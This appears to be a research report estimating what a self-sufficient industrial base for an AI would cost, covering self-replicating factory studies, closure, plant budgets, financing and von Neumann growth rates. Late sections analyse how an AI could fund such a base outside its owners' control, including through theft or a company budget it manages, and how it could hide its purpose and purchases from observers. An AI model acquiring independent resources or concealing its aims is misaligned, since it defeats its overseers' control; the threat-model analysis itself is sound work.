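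Metals, ores and quartz keep almost indefinitely. Iluka's refinery, for example, will start with rare-earth minerals that the company has been setting aside since the 1990s. But liquid helium boils off and photoresist usually expires within about a year, so a closed base would need working plants for both from the start.

Scrap is most useful for copper. The United States recovered about 160,000 tonnes from discarded products in 2025, slightly more than the whole reference case needs. The IEA puts the average recycling rate for the main energy minerals at only about 10% and expects it to reach nearly 20% by 2040. Recycling alone can't supply growth, because an industrial base that doubles in size needs twice the metal it already contains.

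### Low, central and high figures

These figures are for plants that could supply the materials for the whole reference case over three years and then keep it running. The copper mine, for example, would produce 50,000 tonnes a year, a sixth of Quellaveco's output. By the 0.6 rule it would cost $1.9 billion, and a matching smelter and refinery would add $0.3 billion.

| Plants | Low | Central | High |
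|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Lithium and graphite | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Rare earths and magnets | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Polysilicon and quartz | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Steel, aluminum, cement and glass | $2 billion | $5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Gases, acids and minor metals | $2.8 billion | $7 billion | $17.5 billion |
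| **Total** | **$8 billion** | **$20 billion** | **$50 billion** |

The polysilicon is mostly for solar panels, which need about 36,000 tonnes. Binder estimates that the ore contains 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths as of dysprosium, so the rare-earth refinery has to handle up to 9,000 tonnes of mixed oxides a year to get 90 tonnes of dysprosium.

The low case divides the central figures by 2.5. The IEA finds that refineries cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside the leading country, so this roughly assumes that everything is built as cheaply as in China. The high case multiplies the central figures by 2.5 to allow for overruns like the one at Quebrada Blanca and for small plants that cost more than the rule predicts.

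The estimates in the last two rows are the weakest because they are based on rough allowances instead of named projects. Gases, acids and minor metals come from dozens of plants, many of which extract them as by-products. Gallium comes mostly from aluminum refining and germanium largely from zinc refining, so an AI that needed a few tonnes of either might have to build a large aluminum or zinc refinery to get it.

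## How small a closed industrial economy can be

An AI that builds an aluminum refinery to get a few tonnes of gallium also needs the refinery's pumps and furnaces, and the machines that make those. A closed industrial economy has to make everything in each such supply chain. Engineers define an industrial system's "closure" as the share of its parts, materials and energy that it makes for itself. At 100% closure, a system could maintain and copy itself using only ore and sunlight from outside.

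### Measuring closure

People usually measure closure by mass, which makes a system look more independent than it is. Suppose an AI can make all of a 60-kilogram robot except for 3 kilograms of chips, sensors and precision bearings, which include 200 of the robot's 1,000 kinds of part. The AI can then make 95 percent of the robot by mass, but only 80 percent of its kinds of part.

| Measure | Result |
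|---|---|
| Closure by mass | 57 of 60 kilograms, or 95% |
| Closure by kinds of part | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Robots the AI can finish without imports | 0 |

Counting the parts an economy can make for itself is a stricter test of closure than weighing them, but it still treats parts as interchangeable, even though one missing chip stops production as completely as 200 missing parts.

A system also needs designs, process settings and a way to control the work. An AI could handle most of the control itself. The know-how is harder to obtain, since even ASML had to reverse-engineer parts of its own 1990s machine.

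Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that a system must be able to make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. For example, a workshop that can make any bearing but takes a week over each one is too slow.

Imports also grow with the system. At 95% closure by mass, a base that builds 100 tonnes of machinery a year imports 5 tonnes, and one that builds 100,000 tonnes imports 5,000. A stockpile of imports can cover upkeep for a long time, but a growing base would soon use it up.

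### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machines that copy themselves. One old objection was that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the second machine on. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the machine copies it directly.

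Von Neumann later gave a formal proof for a more abstract model, a grid of cells in which each cell has 29 possible states and reacts only to its neighbors. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but not how hard it would be in practice, because that depends on which parts are supplied ready-made. If those parts are complicated enough, the task becomes trivial, as with a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot. A robot factory that buys its chips and actuators is closer to that case than to a closed base.

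### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team tried to design a machine that got no free parts. Its factory would land on the Moon as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, spend a year unpacking, and then make another 100 tonnes of its own machinery every year from lunar soil. The main items in the seed were these:

| Part of the seed | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
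| Solar panels and their supports | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Everything else | 3–4 |
| **Total** | **63–146** |

The team chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much, and partly because some of the plants were already close to the smallest size that would work. For example, the smallest workable plant for extracting elements with acid would weigh about a tonne, and the design had two of 1.25 tonnes each. The team did not calculate a minimum for the whole system, and Freitas and Gilbreath say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

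The team did calculate closure for raw materials. For each chemical element, it worked out how much soil the factory would have to process per tonne of finished machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machines, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminum, so machines that are 20% aluminum need about 3 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery. Copper makes up 14 parts per million of the soil, so machines that are just 0.1% copper would need 75 tonnes of soil per tonne.

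The scarcest element determines how much soil a factory must process. A factory that used 84 elements, like US industry, would need 2,984 tonnes of soil for each tonne of machinery. One that used 28 elements would need 1,631 tonnes, and the team's own design, which used 18, would need 45. All three passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 tonnes, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10%.

Because of this, Freitas and Gilbreath thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10% from Earth. Earlier studies had reached 90% to 96% closure and planned to import the rest as what engineers called "vitamin parts", small, light items such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. But according to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the team's design goal was 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, with only information coming from Earth.

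The factory would therefore have made its own chips, in a plant that the team estimated at 7 tonnes and 20 kilowatts. (The table's lowest figure for making parts can't include this plant.) Chips were much simpler in 1980, but the factory's computers would have needed about 4 million of the best memory chips of the time to provide the required 272 gigabits. A few modern chips could hold that much, but it is very hard to believe that a 7-tonne plant could make them, since a single EUV machine weighs more than the entire seed.

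The study also didn't fully show that all the other parts could be made. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. The team thought that four processes could make most of them: casting in plaster molds, depositing metal vapor, drawing fibers, and laser cutting. It checked this against a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, springs and shafts. A proper check would have needed a list of every part in the seed, which the team expected to take tens of thousands of hours of work.

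Such a list might also be very long, because the machines that make the parts have parts of their own. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and the equipment for making each kind adds r new kinds on average. If the equipment for making those new kinds adds more at the same rate, and so on, the total is 1,000 / (1 − r). That total is 2,000 if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9, and 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and the system can't close. Nobody has measured r for a modern chip industry, but r must be below 1 for the world economy because it makes all its own machines.

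### Starting below full closure

An industry can start before it is fully closed. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) models a lunar industry that begins with simple equipment and becomes more independent over six generations of machines.

The first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes. It includes excavators, small chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. It can't copy itself, but it can make a cruder second generation from poor alloys, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Later generations gradually improve.

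Chips are the last component to be made on the Moon. The third generation of lunar industry makes 90% of its electronics there but still imports every chip. The fourth makes 95% and builds lithography machines, using chips from Earth. The fifth makes its own chips, though less advanced ones than Earth's, and the sixth needs no imported electronics.

The paper has two main results, which are easy to mix up:

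| Case | Landed on the Moon | Industry at the end | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories run at half speed | 12 tonnes | 156 tonnes | 60 |
| Factories run at full speed | 41 tonnes | 40,000 tonnes | 100,000 |

If the lunar industry never makes its own chips, the mass of its imports grows exponentially along with it. This is another instance of the vitamin problem. Chips weigh very little, but the industry eventually needs too many to ship.

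Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and some of their assumptions are generous. They assume each printer makes 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At commercial speeds, a generation might take as long as ten years. They also assume that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

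The model also leaves out economies of scale. The paper calls this cautious because bigger plants would be more efficient. That is true for estimating growth, but it also means the model can't be used to tell whether a plant is too small to work at all. Even so, the plan has a single laboratory making chips for the whole Moon, because copying lithography at every site would be wasteful.

### The argument from specialization

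Small economies rely heavily on imports. In recent years, US imports have been worth about 14% of the country's output. For Estonia, with 1.4 million people, the figure is more than 70%. Estonia could make more for itself, but importing is often cheaper, so its import share overstates how much an economy that size has to import. Still, no country that size makes anything like the full range of modern industrial goods.

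The economist Paul Krugman's theory of trade explains why. Every product has a fixed cost, such as its design and tooling, that is the same whether the factory makes ten or ten million. In a simple version of his model, the number of products an economy can support is

n = L / (σF)

where L is the number of workers, F is the fixed cost of one product measured in workers, and σ is a number that is higher when buyers switch easily between products. An economy with a tenth of the workers makes a tenth as many products and imports the others.

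In Krugman's model, an economy with fewer products is only somewhat worse off, because the products can substitute for one another. Chip production requires inputs that can't replace one another, such as photoresist and etching machines, so an economy that has the resources to make only one of the two can't make chips.

Shalizi (2021) applies similar reasoning to space colonies in *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress*. A self-sufficient colony would have to reproduce a whole industrial economy in miniature, redesign most of the technology for its new surroundings, and spread the cost over very few customers. Each industry might have only one producer, with no competition and few chances to try different approaches. The colonists would accept worse goods at higher prices in exchange for independence. If they traded with Earth instead, they would probably sell raw materials, buy everything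 else and stay dependent.

Some of this matters less for an AI on Earth. Existing machines suit the conditions here, so it wouldn't have to redesign everything. It also might not care about poor consumer goods. A small workforce could cover many trades, because an AI could copy a skill to any number of robots, while a human engineer takes years to learn a second trade. But the AI would still have to pay the fixed costs of the plants and equipment.

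### How many people a Mars colony would need

Estimates for self-sufficient colonies give some idea of the labor needed, though none is based on a count of the jobs. Handmer's *How To Industrialize Mars* (2018) defines self-sufficiency as the ability to make everything at least as fast as it breaks. Handmer thinks a thousand people could make anything given enough time, but could not replace everything as fast as it broke.

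| Estimate | People | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|---|
| Handmer, to make anything slowly | 1,000 | A guess |
| O'Neill, according to Metzger and colleagues | More than 10,000 | An estimate of when an orbiting colony would be profitable, not independent |
| Handmer, to make everything as fast as it breaks | More than 1 million | A rough estimate that he calls difficult to make |
| Zubrin, according to Handmer | Millions | A judgment, with independence taking centuries |
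| Handmer, before improvements in efficiency | 100 million | A figure he supposes in order to show what better methods could do |

Handmer also gives the example of Cuba, which has 11 million people and a mild climate but still imports or recycles practically all its advanced industrial products. This is weak evidence about what is possible, since Cuba is poor as well as small. China is a better test, because it has 1.4 billion people and a huge industrial sector but still can't make leading-edge chips without foreign equipment.

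If a million robots working slowly and half the time do the work of 730,000 people, replacing a colony of a million people would take about 1.4 million robots, and replacing a colony of 100 million would take about 140 million. The real number could be lower, because colonists would spend much of their time keeping themselves alive. It could also be higher, because an AI needs better chips than a colony would.

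One proposed test of a closed economy is for settlers to live indefinitely on a few hectares of the Mojave Desert without bringing in fertilizer, energy or spare parts. Unlike settlers on Mars, they would have air, mild temperatures and ordinary gravity. It would still be extremely hard, because they would need their own machines to make the parts and materials that an outside economy normally supplies, and most of those machines would be idle most of the time.

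### Why a budget doesn't give the answer

Idle machines make the cost of closure hard to estimate. An AI that needs 4% of a fab's output still has to buy the whole fab. In the example below, four linked plants replace the worn-out logic chips in 1 GW of data centers, which takes about 10,000 wafers a year.

| Plant | Needed each year | Smallest plant makes | Share used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
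| Chip fab | 10,000 wafers | 240,000 wafers | 4% | $25 billion |
| Lithography machines | 0.2 machines | 3 machines | 7% | $6 billion |
| Mirrors for those machines | 2 mirrors | 60 mirrors | 3% | $2 billion |
| Polysilicon | 3 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 1% | $0.2 billion |

The fab has six EUV machines, each with ten mirrors. The machines last 30 years, so the fab needs a new one every five years. The $6 billion and $2 billion figures are a split of the central $8 billion estimate for lithography plants and their suppliers. The smallest sizes are assumptions, and a real list would have far more than four plants.

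Together the plants cost $33.2 billion. Counting only the share the AI uses would give $1.5 billion, which is 22 times too low. This mistake is easy to make when estimating the cost of a closed base from an input-output table, because the table shows how much each industry buys from the others but not the size of the smallest plant that could supply those purchases.

Shrinking one plant also does little to reduce the cost of the others. A fab 24 times smaller would still need at least one lithography machine, so the lithography plant would cost as much as before, even though it would build only one machine every 30 years.

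The waste disappears only at a very large scale. To keep the mirror plant busy, the lithography plants would have to make six machines a year. If each machine lasts 30 years, that is enough to maintain 180 machines, or 30 fabs. Those fabs would cost $750 billion and could supply chips for about 130 GW of new data centers a year. So the smallest closed base that uses its plants efficiently could be much larger than the smallest one that works.

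The minimum cost of building everything on a full list of plants is the number of different plants multiplied by the average cost of the smallest version of each. That comes to $20 billion for a thousand plants at $20 million each, or $1 trillion for ten thousand plants at $100 million each. Both pairs of numbers are guesses, and there is no good reason to prefer either without a count of the plants.

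### How far the minimum could shrink

**General-purpose machines** would help most with mechanical parts. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at Ingersoll-Rand with six computer-controlled machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Run by three operators and a supervisor, it took the place of about 30 ordinary machines and 30 operators. An AI could go further by producing in batches, for instance by building enough lithography machines for 30 years and then using the plant's robots and machine tools for something else. This works less well for chemical plants, because equipment for purifying silicon can't do much else.

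**Accepting lower efficiency** could make the economy even smaller. A company's plant has to be large enough to compete on price, but one that only has to work could be much smaller, perhaps a laboratory bench. University laboratories already make simple chips in small numbers, and a chemist can make a few kilograms of a special material without a factory. An AI with no competitors could accept the extra waste and labor. But it would still have to meet Handmer's condition that a base must replace things as fast as they break. For example, a thousand workshops that each make one bearing a week would not be enough for a base that wears out 2,000 a week.

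**Older technology** needs fewer materials and simpler machines. In the lunar design, going from 84 elements to 18 cut the soil it had to process by a factor of 66. Old chips are good enough for controlling motors and pumps, but much worse for running the AI. If each new generation of chips cuts the power needed for the same work by 25% to 30%, as TSMC's recent ones have, then going back ten generations, to chips from around 2004, would raise the power needed for the reference case's data centers from 1 GW to between 18 and 35 GW. The extra power plants would cost far more than a modern fab.

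An AI could avoid much of that penalty by making simple chips in a small, old-fashioned fab and stockpiling the advanced ones. At market prices, a spare set of servers for 1 GW costs about $29 billion and would keep the data centers running for another five to seven years. A base like this could go a long time without suppliers if it didn't try to grow, though it isn't a closed economy.

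## Adding up the bill and comparing it with the money available

A closed base can't be priced firmly without a count of its plants, so the table adds up the parts that have prices and lists guesses in separate rows. It starts with an owned base, adds what a partly closed base needs, and then adds the rest of what a fully closed base needs. Figures are in billions of 2026 dollars.

| Item | Low | Central | High |
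|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, 1 GW | 35 | 50 | 60 |
| Gas power, 3 GW | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Chip plants | 39 | 52 | 75 |
| Learning the chip process | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| One million robots and an assembly plant | 21 | 33 | 108 |
| Stocks and spares, at 10% | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| **Owned base** | **118** | **174** | **311** |
| Extra cost of solar power instead of gas | 11 | 21 | 37 |
| Plants and development for chip-making tools | 21 | 57 | 180 |
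| Fabs for sensors and power chips | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Robot parts plants | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Plants for solar panels, batteries, servers and cooling | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Refineries and chemical plants | 5 | 13 | 33 |
| More stocks and spares, at 10% | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| **Partly closed base** | **173** | **303** | **663** |
| Mines, copper and bulk materials | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| All other plants | 20 | 140 | 1,000 |
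| More stocks and spares, at 10% | 2 | 15 | 102 |
| **Closed base** | **198** | **465** | **1,782** |

Some of these rows are new:

- **Learning the chip process** uses the $15 billion that Japan committed to research at Rapidus. The low figure is a third of that and the high figure is double.
- **Plants for solar panels and other equipment** would have to make about $45 billion of goods over three years, or $15 billion a year. At 50 cents of plant per dollar of yearly output, the rule used for robot parts, they cost about $8 billion.
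- **Refineries and chemical plants** leaves out copper, steel, aluminum, cement and glass, which a partly closed base could buy.
- **All other plants** runs from a thousand small plants to ten thousand larger ones. The central $140 billion is the geometric mean, about seven times the low figure and a seventh of the high one. It is a placeholder, and no evidence favors it over $50 billion or $400 billion.

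The high totals assume that every cost turns out high. If the errors in the five main rows of the owned base were independent, they would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the range would narrow from $118–311 billion to $146–262 billion. The errors aren't fully independent, because a construction boom would raise most of these costs together.

The chip-related rows of the partly closed base add up to $132 billion, somewhat less than the $175 billion to $250 billion the 2021 study estimated for China, which needs far more chips.

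### Which inputs matter most

The estimate for a closed base depends more on the number and size of the other plants than on everything else combined, since that row alone varies by $980 billion. A list of those plants would therefore improve the estimate far more than more accurate prices for fabs or data centers.

Chip-making tools are the largest uncertainty in the cost of a partly closed base, with a range of $159 billion. The price of robots is the second largest, and it is the largest for the owned base. Raising that price from $20,000 to $100,000 each adds $80 billion for a million robots. No other row varies by more than $36 billion.

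The total also depends on the quantities assumed. A second gigawatt of data centers would add $50 billion, plus about $10 billion for the solar power to run it. If the robots work slowly and only half the time, the base would need two million of them, which would add another $30 billion.

### Paying twice for the same chips

The $50 billion for data centers covers the first set of accelerators, which the AI has to buy. After that, its own fab supplies the replacements, so adding ten years of replacement hardware at market prices ($5 billion to $7 billion a year) would inflate the total by $50 billion to $70 billion.

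The same mistake is possible with tools and robots. A partly closed base makes its own chip-making machines, so its bill shouldn't include both the full market price of the machines in its fab and the cost of the plants that build them. The table contains some of this overlap, and removing it requires estimating how much of each price is the supplier's margin.

### Turning prices into production costs

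Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after the direct cost of making its products. Three companies in the chip supply chain have very high ones:

| Company | Gross margin, latest quarter | Production cost per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 74.8% | $25.20 |
| TSMC | 66.4% | $33.60 |
| ASML | 57.5% | $42.50 |

The Nvidia figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Starting 2-nanometer production added costs even for TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker, and was the main reason its margin fell from 67.7% in the previous quarter, according to Market Business News.

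If $25 billion of the $50 billion for a 1 GW data center goes to Nvidia, its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter would equip 4.3 GW, or about 17 GW a year. That is plausible given Patel's forecast of 20 GW of new US capacity in 2026. The table below applies Nvidia's margin to the $25 billion and ASML's margin to the machines in the chip plants, assuming the machines account for half of the plants' $52 billion cost. For each robot, it uses the assumed $20,000 of parts.

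| Purchase | Price | Production cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia hardware for 1 GW | $25 billion | $6 billion | $19 billion |
| Machines for the chip plants | $26 billion | $11 billion | $15 billion |
| One million robots | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

If stocks were reduced in proportion, this would cut the partly closed base from $303 billion to about $255 billion. But an AI could save the first $19 billion only by waiting for its own chips, and it would need other computers to run on in the meantime. So $303 billion is a better guide to what it would have to spend, while $255 billion is closer to the physical cost.

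One possible mistake in a calculation like this is to multiply the three production shares together. That gives 25.2% × 33.6% × 42.5% = 3.6%, or a production cost of $3.60 for a $100 accelerator. This would be correct only if Nvidia bought everything from TSMC and TSMC spent its money only on ASML machines, but Nvidia also buys memory, circuit boards and much else, and TSMC also pays for buildings, chemicals and electricity.

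An estimate can also count the fab twice. TSMC's production cost includes depreciation, a yearly charge for wear on its fabs and machines. The main logic wafers in 1 GW sell for $1.1 billion and, at TSMC's margin, cost about $370 million to make, including depreciation. An estimate that already includes the price of the fab should leave that depreciation out.

Gross margin also isn't all profit. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, ASML kept 44% of its revenue as operating profit, so about 13 cents of each dollar went to research and other overheads. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7%, according to Focus Taiwan. An AI would still have to do the research or obtain the results. The table has a row for developing tools but none for designing chips, which an AI could probably do with some time on its own computers.

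### Replacement and working stocks

A factory needs materials, half-finished goods and spare parts before it can deliver anything. A 2-nanometer fab making 20,000 wafers a month always has about 60,000 wafers in progress, because each takes three months. Engineers often allow 10% to 20% of a chemical plant's total investment for working capital. The table uses 10% because an AI supplying itself doesn't have to wait for customers to pay.

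Replacing hardware costs more than the stocks. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The share is similar in the reference data center, where they are 70% of the cost. Without Nvidia's margin, the hardware for 1 GW costs about $16 billion, or $2.7 billion a year over six years.

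Robots could cost far more to replace. If they last a year, parts for new ones would cost $20 billion a year for an owned base. Total upkeep, including servers, would then equal the cost of the whole base in less than eight years. If the robots last five years, total upkeep falls to about $7 billion a year. An estimate that covers only construction leaves out this difference.

### Why official statistics give a much larger number

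Another way to estimate the cost is to start with all of US industry. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values private business equipment in the United States at $9.3 trillion at the end of 2024, and structures other than homes at $21.2 trillion. Both figures use today's prices and allow for wear, so building everything new would cost more.

Much of that $30.5 trillion is irrelevant to an AI. Hotels and restaurants, for instance, had about $1 trillion of fixed assets in 2023, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. Manufacturing, mining and utilities might account for a third of the total, or about $10 trillion. The one-third share is an assumption, but even a fifth would be about $6 trillion, or 13 times the central estimate for a closed base.

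Most of the difference comes from scale. US industry supplies about 340 million people with cars, food, fuel and medicine. The country generates about 500 GW of electricity on average, and the 3 GW in the reference case is 0.6% of that. The table scales US industry down to that size in two ways, once in direct proportion and once by the 0.6 rule, which makes the smaller industry cost 4.6% as much (0.006⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.046).

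| Industry's share of the $30.5 trillion | Value | Scaled in proportion | Scaled by the 0.6 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | $6.1 trillion | $37 billion | $280 billion |
| A third | $10.2 trillion | $61 billion | $470 billion |
| Half | $15.2 trillion | $91 billion | $710 billion |

The middle result by the 0.6 rule, $470 billion, is almost the same as the central estimate for a closed base, but mostly by luck. Engineers use the rule for single plants, usually over a much smaller range of sizes, and electricity is a crude measure of how much industry an AI needs. The figure also isn't for a closed base, because it leaves out the Dutch lithography machines and Chinese refineries that US industry depends on.

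Scaling in proportion must be wrong for a base this small, because it gives less than the price of the chip plants and data centers alone. Using the unscaled $10 trillion would overstate the cost. Using all US fixed assets, which the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) puts at $95.7 trillion, would overstate it even more, because they include houses and roads.

### Announced money and spent money

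Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. They planned roughly $725 billion after first-quarter results, so only the top of the current range is an increase. By Fitzgerald's count, they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report, gives a lower figure of $496.7 billion for the same nine months, probably because it leaves out some leased equipment.

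Spending plans also change. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering data center capacity. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by September, so it would have to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach even the bottom of its range.

Purchase commitments are even further from actual spending. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases over several years, nearly twice the central estimate for a closed base. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

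Adding buyers' capital spending to their suppliers' revenue would count the same money several times. When Microsoft buys accelerators, the payment is capital spending for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia, and part of it then becomes revenue for TSMC. The buyers' capital spending is enough to measure how much the industry invests.

### Whether anyone could pay

Several companies could pay for an owned base. The table compares the central totals with the four companies' planned spending, taken as $730 billion, and with Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter.

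| Base | Central total | Share of the four companies' 2026 spending | Time for Nvidia to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | $174 billion | 24% | 8 months |
| Partly closed | $303 billion | 42% | 14 months |
| Closed | $465 billion | 64% | 21 months |

At the high estimate of $1.8 trillion, a closed base would cost about as much as the four companies spend in two and a half years. Countries could afford that too, since the world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in buildings and equipment.

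The four companies have little cash to spare, however. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. To build an owned base, they would have to cut other projects or borrow. Borrowing is possible, since they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data center companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

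Nvidia could spend more. It has approval to buy back another $227 billion of its own shares, which is more than an owned industrial base would cost.

An AI developer would find it harder to pay this bill. Patel attributed 2 to 2.5 GW each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting that much at $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt would cost each company $20 billion to $33 billion a year. Building a base of its own over four years would add $44 billion a year.

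The supply of machines is also a limit, however much money is available. The reference case needs a seventh of the EUV machines ASML makes in a year. A rich buyer could outbid others for them, but that would delay someone else's fab.

### Whether an AI could raise the money alone

An AI that rented out 1 GW of computers would take in $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Even with no running costs, it would need 13 to 17 years to collect $174 billion, and its processors would wear out long before then.

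The AI might earn much more by selling skilled work than by renting out its computers. If 1 GW of computers can do the work of 11 million people, and the AI charges $30 an hour for 2,000 hours a year of each person's work, it would earn $660 billion a year and could pay for an owned base in just over three months. But selling that much work would push down its price, and the estimate of 11 million workers could be 100 times too high. If the computers can only do the work of 110,000 people, the AI would earn $6.6 billion a year, which is less than it would get from renting them out.

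In either case, the income would normally go to whoever owns the computers. An AI acting alone would need bank accounts, companies, customers and computers its owners didn't control. Theft would raise little of the money needed. The largest known cryptocurrency theft, from the exchange Bybit in 2025, took about $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the cost of an owned base. An AI that already managed a large company's budget would have a much easier time, since it could direct money the company had already raised.

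### Whether the spending could stay unnoticed

Spending on this scale would be very hard to hide. Investors noticed when Microsoft changed its forecast by $5 billion, and an owned base would cost nearly nine times that every year for four years. The plants would also be hard to hide. TSMC's plan for Brazos County became public through a tax application before TSMC had chosen the site, and the solar panels for a partly closed base would cover about 300 square kilometers.

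An AI's purpose in building factories would be easier to hide than the factories themselves. Tesla and SpaceX are building chip and robot factories openly, for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that influenced a company could argue for the same factories. Someone watching the spending couldn't tell from the factories what the AI intended.

Purchases that make no commercial sense are the most likely to look strange. An example is a plant that builds three lithography machines a year when ASML already sells better ones. Stockpiles would attract less attention. A large company could buy ten years of specialty materials for $1.5 billion without explaining the purchase to investors, although other buyers of dysprosium might notice.

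## Growing a large base from a small one

The central estimate for a closed base is $465 billion, but an AI wouldn't have to pay all of that upfront if part of the base could build the rest. If a base doubled every two years, for example, an AI could begin with a quarter of it and have all of it after four years. The saving depends on how fast the base can grow and how small it can start.

### The growth rate of one industry

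Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Economists call that maximum the von Neumann growth rate. For a single industry it depends on three numbers:

- k, the dollars of buildings and equipment needed to make one dollar of output a year
- a, the share of output used up as materials, energy and other inputs
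- δ, the share of buildings and equipment that wears out each year

An industry with capital K makes K/k of output a year. After using up its inputs it has (1 − a)K/k left, and it must spend δK of that on replacing what has worn out. The remainder becomes new capital. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/k − δ

Suppose a factory has $100 million of capital and makes $100 million of goods a year. If it uses up $40 million of inputs and loses $10 million to wear, it has $50 million left to invest, so g is 0.5 a year. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by g, or 1.4 years. Dividing 1 by 0.5 to get two years is a common mistake, because it ignores what the new equipment produces before the doubling is complete.

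The formula treats labor as free. An AI would need robots and computers to do the work, and their cost goes into k.

### Many industries at once

A real economy needs many kinds of goods in the right proportions, so the single numbers become tables:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

x is the yearly output of every sector. For each dollar of a sector's output, A gives the dollars of each good it uses up, D gives the amount of each good it needs to replace worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it must hold. In the equation, all output goes to inputs, replacement or growth. The von Neumann rate is the largest g for which the equation has a solution, and that solution gives the fastest-growing mix of sectors.

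In a hypothetical economy that makes only steel and machines, a dollar of machines uses 40 cents of steel. Steel mills need $2 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, while machine shops need 70 cents. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. To make $1 of machines a year, the economy needs 0.4 × $2 + $0.70 = $1.50 of machines. Its growth rate is therefore 1/1.5 − 0.1 = 0.57 a year, and it doubles every 1.2 years. If it has too few steel mills, it has to build those first, however many machine shops it has.

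### What US data give

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for the United States, using the government's 2017 tables for 398 sectors. He adds one sector for robots and one for computing. He assumes that robots and AIs replace every worker, but that each industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

The growth rate depends on how many hours the factories run. In the table below, the middle column is for wartime-style operation around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. The last column is for operation with no stops. Each row adds a cost to the row above it.

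| Costs included | Today's schedules | Around the clock | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| **Doubling time with all costs** | **1.5 years** | **1.2 years** | **0.7 years** |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. The middle column is safer for an estimate, since robots that often break down would also stop production.

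At $30,000 each, robots have little effect on the rate. If robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing power, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for the mining costs and delays. These tenfold increases are roughly enough to account for the slow, unreliable robots discussed earlier, which do about a sixth as much work.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With coarser tables, free labor and today's schedules, Binder finds an average rate of 0.54 across rich countries, the same as his figure for the United States using that method. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39.

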